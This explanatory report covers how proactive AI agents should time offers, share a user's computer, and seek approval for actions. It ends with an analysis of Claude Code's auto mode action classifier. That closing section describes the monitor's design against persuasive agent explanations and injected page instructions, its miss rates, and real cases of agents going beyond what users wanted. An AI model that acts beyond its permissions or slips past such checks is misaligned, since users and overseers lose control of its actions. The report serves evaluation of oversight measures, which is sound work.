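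Being interrupted to type four characters, which took an average of 4.4 seconds, tripled the rate at which students then did the wrong step. Typing two letters took 2.8 seconds and doubled it. The students had lost their place but could still concentrate, since those who chose the right step were no more likely than usual to make a mistake in doing it. The increase in wrong steps had gone by the second step after the interruption.

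*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a real case in which an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist to give new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

Copying amounts into an expense portal is also a sequence of steps, and a three-second pop-up between two fields could make the employee skip one. The risk is probably smaller than in the experiment, where nothing on the screen showed the students which step came next, because a half-completed form shows the employee where they stopped. The agent can help by leaving the cursor and the page where they were.

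### Popular figures that the studies do not support

In an interview with Gallup, Gloria Mark, who led the email experiment, said that people took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to work they had left, counting only work they resumed the same day. In between, they had usually worked on about two other things. The figure is widely misquoted as the time it takes to refocus after an interruption.

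The closest published figure is in *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005). Observers with stopwatches followed 24 office workers for more than 700 hours in total. People resumed 77% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds (standard deviation nearly 55 minutes) and an average of 2.26 other pieces of work. In about half of the interruptions, people broke off without a call or visitor to prompt them.

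This cannot be refocusing time, because the Microsoft employees responded within 15 seconds to about four alerts an hour. If they had needed 23 minutes to refocus after each response, they would have lost more than 90 minutes of every hour. The same reasoning applies to the times that Iqbal and Horvitz measured, so a designer should not count 10 or 25 minutes as the time lost to one unwanted offer.

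In the UNRAVEL experiment, interruptions increased one kind of error, in a task designed to produce that error. The result doesn't show that interruptions double or triple mistakes in general.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four methods of interrupting a person, using the example of someone who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents monitor for events that might affect its mission. The methods apply just as well to an agent that has information for an office worker.

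| Method | What happens | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The agent stops the user's work and insists on a response | Matters where seconds count, such as a payment about to go to the wrong account | The user has no chance to reach a good stopping place |
| Negotiated | The agent signals that it has something, and the user decides when or whether to look | Most suggestions | Deciding takes a little effort, and the user may put it off too long |
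| Mediated | A separate program receives the message and decides when to pass it on | People who hear from many agents and applications | Somebody has to supervise the mediator |
| Scheduled | The agent saves everything for fixed times, such as every 15 minutes | Progress reports and questions that can wait | Urgent matters wait too |

McFarlane compared the methods with 36 people who played a computer game and also had to handle a matching task that kept interrupting it. Negotiation worked best overall. Immediate delivery was better only when small differences in how promptly people handled the interruption were critical. Playing a game is very different from office work, but the main result fits the Microsoft study, where people kept their alerts on to know about new messages and preferred to choose when to switch.

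An offer to collect receipts is almost never urgent, so it doesn't need to take over the screen. A permission prompt can be more urgent, because the agent may be unable to continue until the user answers.

### Waiting for a breakpoint

An agent can also choose when to make a suggestion. People who watch somebody work tend to divide the activity into units at similar points, called breakpoints. *Oasis* (2010), a framework for timing notifications, distinguishes fine, medium and coarse breakpoints. For the employee, these might be finishing one row of the spreadsheet, finishing all the hotel entries, and closing the claim.

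Breakpoints help because the user has less to keep in mind at those moments. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, estimated how mental workload rises and falls during several computer tasks. They interrupted people at the boundaries with the lowest workload, the boundaries with the highest, or random moments. People interrupted at the lowest points resumed work sooner and were less annoyed. The beginning of a task also seems to be a bad time to interrupt. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people searching through a list were more likely to forget what they were looking for if an instant message arrived early in the search.

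Breakpoints are hard to recognise from outside. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that statistical models detected breakpoints in unfamiliar tasks reasonably well but distinguished small ones from large ones less well than expected. Holding notifications until a breakpoint still reduced frustration. An agent that can read the screen has more information than those models had. For instance, it can see that the employee has just sent an email and closed the window.

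### Waiting up to a time limit

A breakpoint may be slow to come. Under bounded deferral, the agent waits until the user is free or until a time limit runs out, and then delivers the message regardless. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, show how to choose the limit. Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy user, *λ* the rate at which busy users become free, and *d* the cost of each further minute of delay. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

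*λ* × *c* > *d*

The left side is the expected saving from waiting a minute, because the user may become free and the interruption would then cost nothing. The right side is the cost of that wait.

To see how long people stay busy, Achloptas and Horvitz analysed logs from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The 4,803 busy spells they found lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. That average makes *λ* about 1.4 per minute. If an interruption wastes 5 minutes, the agent should keep waiting unless each minute of delay wastes more than 1.4 × 5 = 7 minutes, which is true of hardly any suggestion.

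The answer changes if the employee is in a workshop and such spells last an hour on average. Then *λ* is 1/60, and waiting is worthwhile only if the loss from each minute's delay is less than 5/60 of a minute, or 5 seconds. The loss may well exceed that if the agent cannot continue without an answer, but it won't if the agent is offering to tidy up the spreadsheet.

If the harm from delay stays constant, then under the formula the agent should either interrupt now or wait as long as it takes. A time limit makes sense when delay becomes more harmful later. For example, if the finance department closes October's claims at five o'clock, the agent can wait for a free moment until perhaps four and then interrupt anyway.

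The 43-second figure calls for some caution because the employees had defined "busy" in advance by which application was in use and whether the computer could hear a conversation. Someone who glanced at another window might therefore have counted as free while still deep in thought.

Bounded deferral also assumes that the user will eventually want the message. This is usually true of email, but many suggestions are no longer useful after a delay. If the employee has collected the receipts by hand while the agent waited, the agent should drop the offer.

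### Studies of assistants that speak first

The older studies used phone calls, alerts and invented tasks. More recent work tests AI assistants that offer help, mostly with programming and writing.

In *Assistance or Disruption*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) present a programming assistant they built, Codellaborator, which watches a code editor and offers help when the programmer seems to have reached a boundary between tasks. Eighteen people tried three versions. The first responded only when asked. The second offered help without being asked, through chat messages and direct changes to the code. The third also showed the assistant as a moving cursor and could attach a conversation to a particular place in the code.

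People understood the assistant's responses faster in the second version than in the first, but the second version disrupted their work, and they often didn't know what the assistant was doing. The third version reduced both problems. Good timing was therefore not enough, and people also needed to see what the assistant was working on. The third version added both the cursor and the attached conversations, so it is unclear from the experiment which helped more. Some participants also felt they understood their own code less well, which better timing would not prevent.

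Making fewer suggestions can also help. Bui and Evangelopoulos report that Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a programming assistant with 65 participants. User preference was 90% for a version that took account of what the programmer was doing and 47% for a persistent version. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot come from a single vote between the two versions. Still, the large gap suggests that people who like proactive help can be put off by too much of it.

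According to the same review, Al Awad and colleagues (2025) delayed an AI model's code suggestions and adjusted the delay based on how developers responded. Over two months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and wasted calls to the model fell by 75%.

An acceptance rate can rise because people accept more suggestions or because they see fewer bad ones. A rough calculation supports the second explanation. At the old rate, developers would accept 49 of every 1,000 suggestions and leave 951. If "wasted calls" means suggestions that nobody accepted, and people did the same amount of coding, a 75% cut would leave about 238 unaccepted suggestions. At the new acceptance rate, developers would accept about 54 suggestions in addition to those 238. They would have roughly 700 fewer distractions, which is a real improvement, but about as many useful suggestions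 as before, even though the acceptance rate rose nearly fourfold.

An assistant can also interrupt users during a conversation they started. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with help from GPT-4o. The study used the transcripts to estimate two kinds of mental load: intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load, which comes from how information is presented, for example when an answer mixes several topics.

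Work that used more of the model's content tended to be better. Higher extraneous load was associated with worse work, about three times as strongly as intrinsic load was. Of the behaviours examined, the model switching to a different task most strongly predicted a decline in quality. Less experienced people did worst under extraneous load but also gained the most from the model's content.

These are associations, and nobody measured mental load directly. People who were already struggling may have had more confusing conversations. The pattern still suggests an easy precaution. If the employee asks which account code a taxi belongs to, the agent should answer that question and mention the missing hotel receipt later.

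### A week of offers to writers

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent record of timing. Sixteen employees of a large software company spent a week writing whatever they liked in an editor with AI "partners" that they could design themselves, for example to supply evidence or challenge an argument. A five-second pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection could trigger a partner, provided that the draft also met a condition the writer had set, such as containing a claim without evidence.

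The offer first appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Writers could ignore it, click to read a suggestion, or go further and have the AI write the change.

| Moment of the offer | Offers | Ignored | Read only | Had the AI write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| After selecting text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
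| All | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Pauses were the least reliable signal. A writer who stops typing may be stuck, or may be working out the next sentence and want to be left alone. Lumière's builders faced the same ambiguity in the 1990s. Selecting text is more informative because it shows what the writer is thinking about, although it is also closer to asking for help.

The writers received an offer of help about once per minute of writing and ignored most of them, yet they rated the timing 7.9 out of 10 on average. They liked that the tags stayed outside the main text and disappeared without a click. An ignored offer therefore does not always annoy the writer, and Coco's rule of counting every unopened suggestion as a mistake may be too strict for such an unobtrusive display.

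The ratings come from volunteers who used AI for writing at least weekly and had designed the partners themselves. The study did not include a version without unrequested offers for comparison, and Zhang and colleagues intended it as an exploration rather than a test of whether the tool works. Its evidence is stronger for quiet offers that fade than for making an offer every minute.

### How many offers have to be good

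Whether offers are worthwhile on balance depends on how many are good, how much a good one saves and how much a bad one costs. Let *p* be the share of good offers, *s* the time a good one saves after subtracting the time it takes to deal with, and *b* the time a bad one costs. The offers save time overall when

*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, or *p* > *b* / (*s* + *b*)

If a good offer saves 4 minutes and a bad one wastes 1, more than one offer in five must be good (*p* > 1/5). If a bad one wastes 5 minutes, *p* must be above 5/9, or about 56%.

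| Cost of a bad offer | Share of good offers needed | Result of 10 offers if half are good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds (a glance at a fading tag) | 1% | Saves nearly 20 minutes |
| 1 minute | 20% | Saves 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 56% | Loses 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 71% | Loses 30 minutes |

The last column matters because about half the offers were good in tests of Coco and of Lu and colleagues' agent. An agent with that record can save a lot of time or waste it, depending on how it delivers the offers. Making bad offers easier to ignore may therefore be simpler than improving the agent's guesses.

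The 56% figure assumes that a bad offer wastes 5 minutes because the user follows poor advice and has to undo the result. If 4 of those minutes are instead lost to bad timing, a good offer at the same moment loses them too, and its saving falls from 4 minutes to nothing. An agent that always interrupts at a bad moment therefore can't save the user time overall, however well it guesses what the user wants.

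The calculation includes only time, but the email experiment found higher stress without slower work. A designer who relies on the calculation alone will therefore tend to allow too many suggestions.

### Signs of bad timing

If a user closes an offer within a second or two, they probably objected to the timing rather than the content, because they hadn't had time to read it. Comparing responses to the same kind of offer at different moments helps to check this. If an employee closes offers to match receipts while typing but accepts them after sending an email, the agent should wait until the email is sent. If they decline at both times, the offer itself is the problem.

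Users who turn offers off lose the useful ones too, so by then they are well aware of how disruptive the interruptions are. Their dismissals also stop appearing in the log, and an average taken only over active users will look better because the most annoyed people are no longer counted. A "not now" button that pauses offers for an hour gives users a milder option and lets the designer notice the problem earlier.

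The agent can measure how slowly the user returns to work after a suggestion by timing how long they take to get back to the earlier window and stay there. Iqbal and Horvitz counted a return only if the user stayed for more than 15 seconds. The fair comparison is how long the same user takes to return after leaving similar work unprompted. This requires recording activity outside the agent, so a short trial with the user's consent is easier to justify than permanent logging.

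People sometimes accept a suggestion just to clear it from the screen, then undo it later. An employee on a phone call might approve eight suggested categories and change five of them the next morning, but the acceptance rate would still count all eight as successes. In the writing study, people kept 84% of the text they had the AI write, but they made that choice immediately. Checking again a day later would show how much of it they still wanted.

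## Letting a person and an agent work on the same computer

When an employee accepts an agent's offer to start the expense claim, the employee is usually still using the screen, pointer and keyboard. The agent can borrow them, work in windows behind the employee's own, use a second desktop on the same machine, or run on a remote computer.

| Where the agent works | What the user can see | What the agent can reach | When both want the same thing | How the user stops it |
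|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own pointer and keyboard | Every click as it happens | Applications the user has allowed, with the user's logins | One of them has to wait | A stop key or button |
| Background windows in the same session | The agent's windows, after bringing them forward | The same | They can collide in an application, a file or the clipboard | A stop button, or quitting the agent's app |
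| A separate desktop or account | A second desktop in a window, or a status panel | All the user's logins and files, or only those the user shares | Typing never collides, but shared files can | Cancelling from the panel or ending the agent's session |
| A remote virtual machine | Progress messages, perhaps a live picture | What the user uploads or signs in to there | They collide only in online accounts and shared documents | A cancel command; shutting the laptop has no effect |

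### Sharing the pointer, or working behind it

An agent disrupts the user most when it takes over the pointer. When OpenAI's computer use for Windows came out in May 2026, it ran on the active desktop, moved the user's pointer and could not work in the background of the same Windows session, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*. A long office task could therefore keep an employee from using the computer for about 40 minutes.

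The documentation for Claude's command-line coding tool describes several precautions for sharing a computer with an agent. Only one Claude session can control the machine at a time. The software hides every application the user has not approved and restores them at the end. The window where the user follows the session stays visible but is left out of screenshots, so Claude never reads its own output. Pressing Esc anywhere stops the agent and returns control to the user.

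On Macs, an agent can now work without moving the user's pointer. OpenAI offered this first, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac*. Claude followed at the start of September, according to Gangwar's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026). Google's Gemini gained a similar feature in November, according to Levytam's *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (2026).

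The accessibility tree lets software operate a control directly, so an agent can press a button in a background window without bringing the window to the front or moving the user's pointer. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open computer-using agent from Alibaba that can work this way. If a button is missing from the tree, the agent has to click on what it sees instead.

According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail, then a browser, and uses the desktop only as a last resort. For the expense claim, Claude could search the inbox through a connector and fill in the portal in a browser, so it might share only a desktop spreadsheet with the employee. On macOS 15 or later, Claude works on the desktop in background windows by default. It asks permission before using each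 application and the first time in a session that a task needs the full screen, and it generally waits while the user is typing. Users can choose a "Full control" setting to let Claude take over the screen instead.

An agent that waits for the user to stop typing avoids mixing its keystrokes with theirs, but the user may have paused without finishing. If an employee filling in a spreadsheet stops to work out whether a dinner counts as business, Claude may start changing the same spreadsheet.

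OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes similar background work on a Mac, where the user approves each application and can make that approval permanent. The agent can also use a locked Mac if the owner turns this on and starts the task from another device. It unlocks the machine temporarily and covers every display. If anyone touches the keyboard or pointer, the agent stops and the Mac locks again.

Application permissions limit which programs an agent may operate, but its actions in one program can still affect others. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", meaning no sealed environment that would keep a mistake from spreading. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, for example, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never allowed Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening.

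### A second desktop on the same machine

Remote Desktop in Windows lets people work on a distant computer. *UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system, built mainly at Microsoft, that uses this feature to connect a computer to itself. The agent works on a second desktop, shown in a window that the user can move, resize or minimise. Each desktop has its own queue of mouse and keyboard events, so the agent's typing can't end up in the user's email. A panel on the main desktop shows progress, and the user can cancel the task or answer a question there without opening the agent's window.

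Programs on UFO2's second desktop still run with the user's identity, credentials and network connection. The user doesn't have to set up accounts again, but a message the agent sends by mistake goes out in the user's name, and the agent can presumably overwrite the user's files. Zhang and colleagues evaluated UFO2 mainly by task success and number of steps, which don't show how much work a person can do undisturbed while the agent runs.

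Microsoft's agent workspace for Windows gives each agent its own account. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a contained space where the agent has its own desktop and only a limited view of the user's. According to *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent can use applications installed for everyone on the machine and can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can choose whether Windows always allows access, never allows it, or asks each time. The permission covers all six folders together, so an agent given access to fetch receipts from Downloads can also read and change everything in Documents.

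Separate accounts make it easier to tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee changed a file. Windows treats the agent much like another person at the machine. When a user tries to shut down, Windows can warn that "someone else is still using this PC", which Microsoft lists as a known problem. In December 2025 the workspace was still a preview and off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and this enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

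Another approach is to copy the user's whole workspace, including its files, running programs and open windows. In *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), the user keeps the original while the agent works in the copy. The system discards the copy if the work goes wrong. Otherwise, the copy can replace the original, or the system can merge selected changes into the original. Copying has to be fast because an agent may need a fresh copy before each risky action. TClone shares unchanged memory between the copies, which made whole tasks run 1.9 times as fast as they did with copies of a conventional virtual machine.

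Discarding a copy of the user's workspace doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken outside it, such as messaging a hotel or submitting a claim. Huang and colleagues therefore allow for limits on how work in a copy can affect the outside world, and for approval before sensitive changes reach the user's workspace.

The user may not need to see a second desktop. *Calm Agent* (2026) presents Orvlet, a prototype that operates web pages in an isolated background browser and shows only a small panel of controls, such as music controls beside a manuscript. The work continues when the user collapses the panel. That suits music, but an employee who collapsed an expense agent's panel could easily think the agent had stopped. The interface should therefore have separate buttons for hiding the panel and stopping the agent.

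### A computer somewhere else

A remote agent usually runs on a provider's server in a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a complete computer. Huang and colleagues point out that this leaves the user's own PC intact, but the user has to move data and working context to a place the provider controls. For the expense claim, the employee would have to upload receipts and sign in to the portal again, and the agent might not be able to reach the portal if it only works on the company network.

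Remote machines are useful for long jobs. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes cloud sessions for programming that continue after the user closes the app or shuts down the computer. The user can check on them from a browser or phone. Claude's local computer use needs the machine awake and the app open, so an employee who shuts the laptop to stop an agent will succeed only if the agent is running locally. Intervening directly can also be harder in a cloud session, because users have to ask Claude to change the files, whereas they can edit a local session's files themselves.

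The expense claim involves the employee's own files and accounts, so a remote machine is a poor choice. Background windows are enough if the employee can avoid using the spreadsheet for a while. A separate account is worth setting up when the agent will run for hours or read many pages written by strangers.

### Where the person and the agent collide

The user's typing goes to whichever window has focus. If an agent brings the portal to the front while the employee is writing an email, the rest of the sentence may end up in the claim, or the Enter key may submit a form. Separate desktops prevent this. Within one session, the remedy is to tie each action to a particular window. The programming kit that Zhou and colleagues released with OpenGCUA, for example, specifies the device, application, window or tab for every operation. OpenAI advises users to cancel the task if its agent starts working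 in the wrong window.

Programs in the same session normally share a clipboard too. If the employee copies an address and the agent then copies an amount, the employee will paste the amount. An agent can avoid this by entering text directly.

The gap between an agent's look and its click matters more on a shared screen, because the employee may scroll or switch tabs in the meantime. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed this gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Suppose the employee changes something in the agent's window once a minute on average, at random moments. The chance of a change during an average gap is

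1 − e^(−6.51/60) ≈ 10%

Xu's remedy is to check the screen again immediately before acting and hold back the action if something has changed. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. If a change can go undetected only during that time, the chance of missing one falls to about 0.17%, or one action in 600.

Before each action in a planned series, UFO2 checks that the button still exists and is available by querying Windows instead of examining a screenshot. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent planned to click "Paste", "Quick Style" and "Grid Filled". The third button disappeared after the second click, so the system stopped and the agent planned again. A submit button can pass this check even though somebody has changed the amount above it, so the agent should also reread the form before submitting anything.

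Designers also want agents to take fewer screenshots, because each one takes time and costs money. OpenGCUA lets the model decide when it needs a new one, and Zhou and colleagues found that this did not lower the scores of the two models they report. But a benchmark has no user who might change the screen between screenshots. On a shared machine, any user input in the agent's window should trigger a new screenshot.

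When a person and an agent edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's work without any error message. Suppose the employee has the October spreadsheet open when the agent adds twelve rows to it and saves. If the employee then saves the older version, those rows may disappear. The file editor in Anthropic's desktop app warns users when a file has changed since they opened it, and lets them overwrite the new version or discard their own edits. For programming, the app gives each session its own copy of the project, so changes stay separate until the user commits them.

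Merging edits is harder with spreadsheets than with program code. A simpler approach is to have the agent write to its own draft file. The employee then checks the draft and copies rows from it. The employee should also save before handing over, because an agent that reads the file from disk can't see unsaved changes.

The user's logged-in accounts are the most serious problem, because a website can't easily tell the agent and the user apart. OpenAI warns that sites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the user's own. Most tasks need far less access than a normal desktop gives. Huang and colleagues found that an unrestricted machine exposed more than 100,000 files, while agents and people doing OSWorld tasks accessed orders of magnitude fewer.

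Permission for a whole application is too broad when that application is a browser. GitHub (2026) demonstrated computer use in its Copilot assistant by having it work through an expense report in Safari. Copilot asks for permission before it controls an application, but approving Safari presumably gives it access to every site where the user is signed in, such as their bank's.

Anthropic restricts browsers more tightly. In its coding app, Claude's screen control can look at a browser but can't click or type in it. To act on websites, Claude uses either a built-in browser or an extension for the user's own Chrome. The built-in browser has none of the user's saved logins, and Claude needs approval for each site where it acts. The extension shares the user's logged-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes the same choice between a built-in browser and the user's Chrome.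 The built-in browser suits the expense claim better because the employee can sign in to only the portal there and keep their own browser free.

The agent's screenshots can include private windows. Anthropic warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the applications it is allowed to use, and recommends closing sensitive files first. Automatically hiding unapproved applications does much of the same job, and a separate desktop keeps most private windows out of view. Neither protects private material inside an approved application. An agent searching an inbox for hotel receipts may find a message from a doctor, so the employee might save the receipts to a folder and give the agent access only to that folder.

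### Taking over and handing back

Sooner or later the employee will need to do something in the middle of the agent's work. A clean takeover and return has five steps:

1. The agent pauses. It finishes or abandons its current action and drops any others it had lined up.
2. It shows the state of the work: which window it was using, what it has completed, what it has not saved and why it stopped.
3. The user acts. Meanwhile the agent neither clicks nor takes screenshots.
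4. The user hands control back with a button or a message.
5. The agent reads the screen again, works out what has changed and revises its next steps before continuing.

The operator needs one control to stop the agent and another to correct it. In Anthropic's coding sessions, a stop button interrupts Claude immediately, but Claude reads a typed correction only after its current action finishes. A typed correction works well for a wrong expense category, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent is already sending.

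The user should hand control back explicitly. An agent that resumes whenever typing stops could interrupt a user who has only paused, for example to find a phone. UFO2 has a waiting state in which the agent does nothing until the user answers, and a user takeover could use the same mechanism.

The fifth step matters because the agent's last screenshot is out of date. If the employee has deleted a duplicate expense, the third line of the form is now a different expense. A system that can return to earlier versions, such as TClone, also needs to save a new version at this point. Otherwise, undoing the agent's next mistake could erase the employee's work too.

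### Signing in for the expense claim

The employee can keep the agent away from the bank login. Anthropic recommends against giving Claude's computer use access to banking apps, and OpenAI advises users to stay present for anything involving payments or credentials. The employee can sign in to the bank alone, download October's card charges as a file and give it to the agent, which can then match the receipts without access to the transfer page.

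Suppose the company portal signs the agent out after it has entered six of nine expenses. The agent stops, reports that it has entered six but the last may not have saved, and asks the employee to sign in. The employee opens the agent's browser, checks that the address is the company's, and enters the password and a code from their phone. The agent takes no screenshots until the employee presses "Continue", so the password and code stay out of its record.

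The agent then reads the page again, because the portal may have opened on its home page, where the click planned for line seven would land on something else. It finds October's draft and compares its lines with the spreadsheet. If only five were saved, the agent enters the sixth again, because continuing from line seven would leave the claim one expense short.

Where the employee signs in depends on where the agent works. With background windows, the employee can use the same browser as the agent. UFO2's second desktop inherits the employee's credentials, so the employee may only need to log in again when the portal's session expires. If the agent has its own Windows account, the employee will probably have to log in inside its workspace, because the six shared folders don't normally include the browser's saved sessions. On a remote machine, the employee has to type a company password into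 a computer that somebody else runs, which the employer may not allow.

When the draft is ready, the employee can sign the agent's browser out of the portal, then read and submit the claim from their own browser. This leaves the agent without an open login that it could use to submit the claim by mistake.

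## Choosing which actions need approval, and from whom

The agent takes hundreds of actions before the employee reads the finished claim, and somebody has to decide in advance which of them need permission. There are five main arrangements for approval, and most products combine several.

| Arrangement | What the user does | The case for it | Signs that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
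| Approve every action | Answers a permission prompt before each one | The agent does nothing the user has not seen; suits short jobs and a first trial of an agent | Answers come within a second, or the user adds broad "always allow" rules |
| Approve listed kinds of action | Answers prompts only for payments, logins, messages, deletions and the like | Few prompts, each about something serious | Harm comes from an action that nobody listed |
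| Approve the plan once | Reads the plan and lets the agent carry it out | One decision, made while changes are still cheap | The agent departs from the plan, or the user keeps stopping it halfway |
| Automated action check | Hears only about the cases that the check refers back | Works at the same standard all day and allows long runs | Frequent blocks on harmless work, or a harmful action that got through |
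| Confine the agent | Limits its files, accounts and network connections beforehand | Limits the damage from every mistake, including unnoticed ones | The agent keeps needing things outside its limits, and the user loosens them to get work done |

Approving every action becomes impractical on long jobs. The conference claim task in *OSWorld 2.0* took 493 steps. If a user spent five seconds approving each one, the approvals would take 41 minutes, about as long as a current agent needs for a whole task.

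A list of actions that need approval works best as a fixed rule in the software. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it". The automated check enforces that limit but may lose it when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, whereas a rule in the settings file isn't lost this way.

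### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated check, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could reflect either users becoming less careful or agents proposing fewer harmful actions.

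The comparison with plans is suggestive, but the two cases differ. In Claude Code, a user who wants to change a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and explains what to change, so some of the 39% are ordinary revisions. People are also more likely to have preferences about a plan than about a single command. Still, the figures show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But the plan-then-execute study found that people trusted most of the flawed plans, so a high rejection rate doesn't mean that they catch the errors.

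People's efforts to avoid approval prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic and OpenAI both found users writing rules broad enough to let almost any command through, which leaves them with less protection than if only a short list of serious actions needed approval.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is an automated action check that Anthropic first offered as a research preview. It handles each action as follows:

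1. Rules set by the user or the organisation come first. They can allow a kind of action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule that would allow arbitrary programs to run.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. A separate model, the classifier, judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't see the pages and files the agent has read, which might contain instructions from an attacker.
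4. The classifier makes a quick first decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again with more reasoning.
5. If the answer is still no, the agent learns the reason and either tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting.

The second look exists to avoid needless blocks. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic found that in the missed cases the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The article concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

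On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. It is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

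### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic supported the change with a controlled experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study, in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode.

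The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
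| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these reviewers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands), because they caught just six of the 116 that the check missed. The other 110, about one in ten of all the commands, got past both, which is a reason to limit what an agent can reach as well as review what it does.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't mention whether the vendor placed the planted prompt at random. If the placement wasn't random, the people who saw the prompt late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster.

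Fatigue can't explain the whole result, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Showing fewer prompts would therefore not be enough. Users also need to understand from each prompt what the action will do.

The earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile shows what the decline costs. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and answering a prompt takes five seconds. If the user has a 17% chance of catching the danger, asking is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than about eight hours of work:

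5 seconds / (0.001 × 0.17) ≈ 8.2 hours

At a 5% chance, the harm has to exceed about 28 hours. The formula also leaves out the effect of each prompt on how carefully the user reads the next one.

### How far the result reaches

Anthropic was studying its own product, and a result in favour of auto mode supported a change it wanted to make. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

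The testers were not working on their own projects either. They had nothing of their own to lose and didn't know which files mattered, so they were probably less careful than an owner would be. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. A check that compares each action with the user's request should therefore catch the planted commands more easily than real mistakes. The article also doesn't report how many harmless actions the testers and auto mode stopped in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

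None of these doubts could easily reverse a gap of 800 to 6, so the experiment is convincing evidence that the check beats habitual clicking when a command is plainly dangerous. It doesn't show that the check beats an attentive owner, or that it can judge actions whose danger depends on facts only the user knows.

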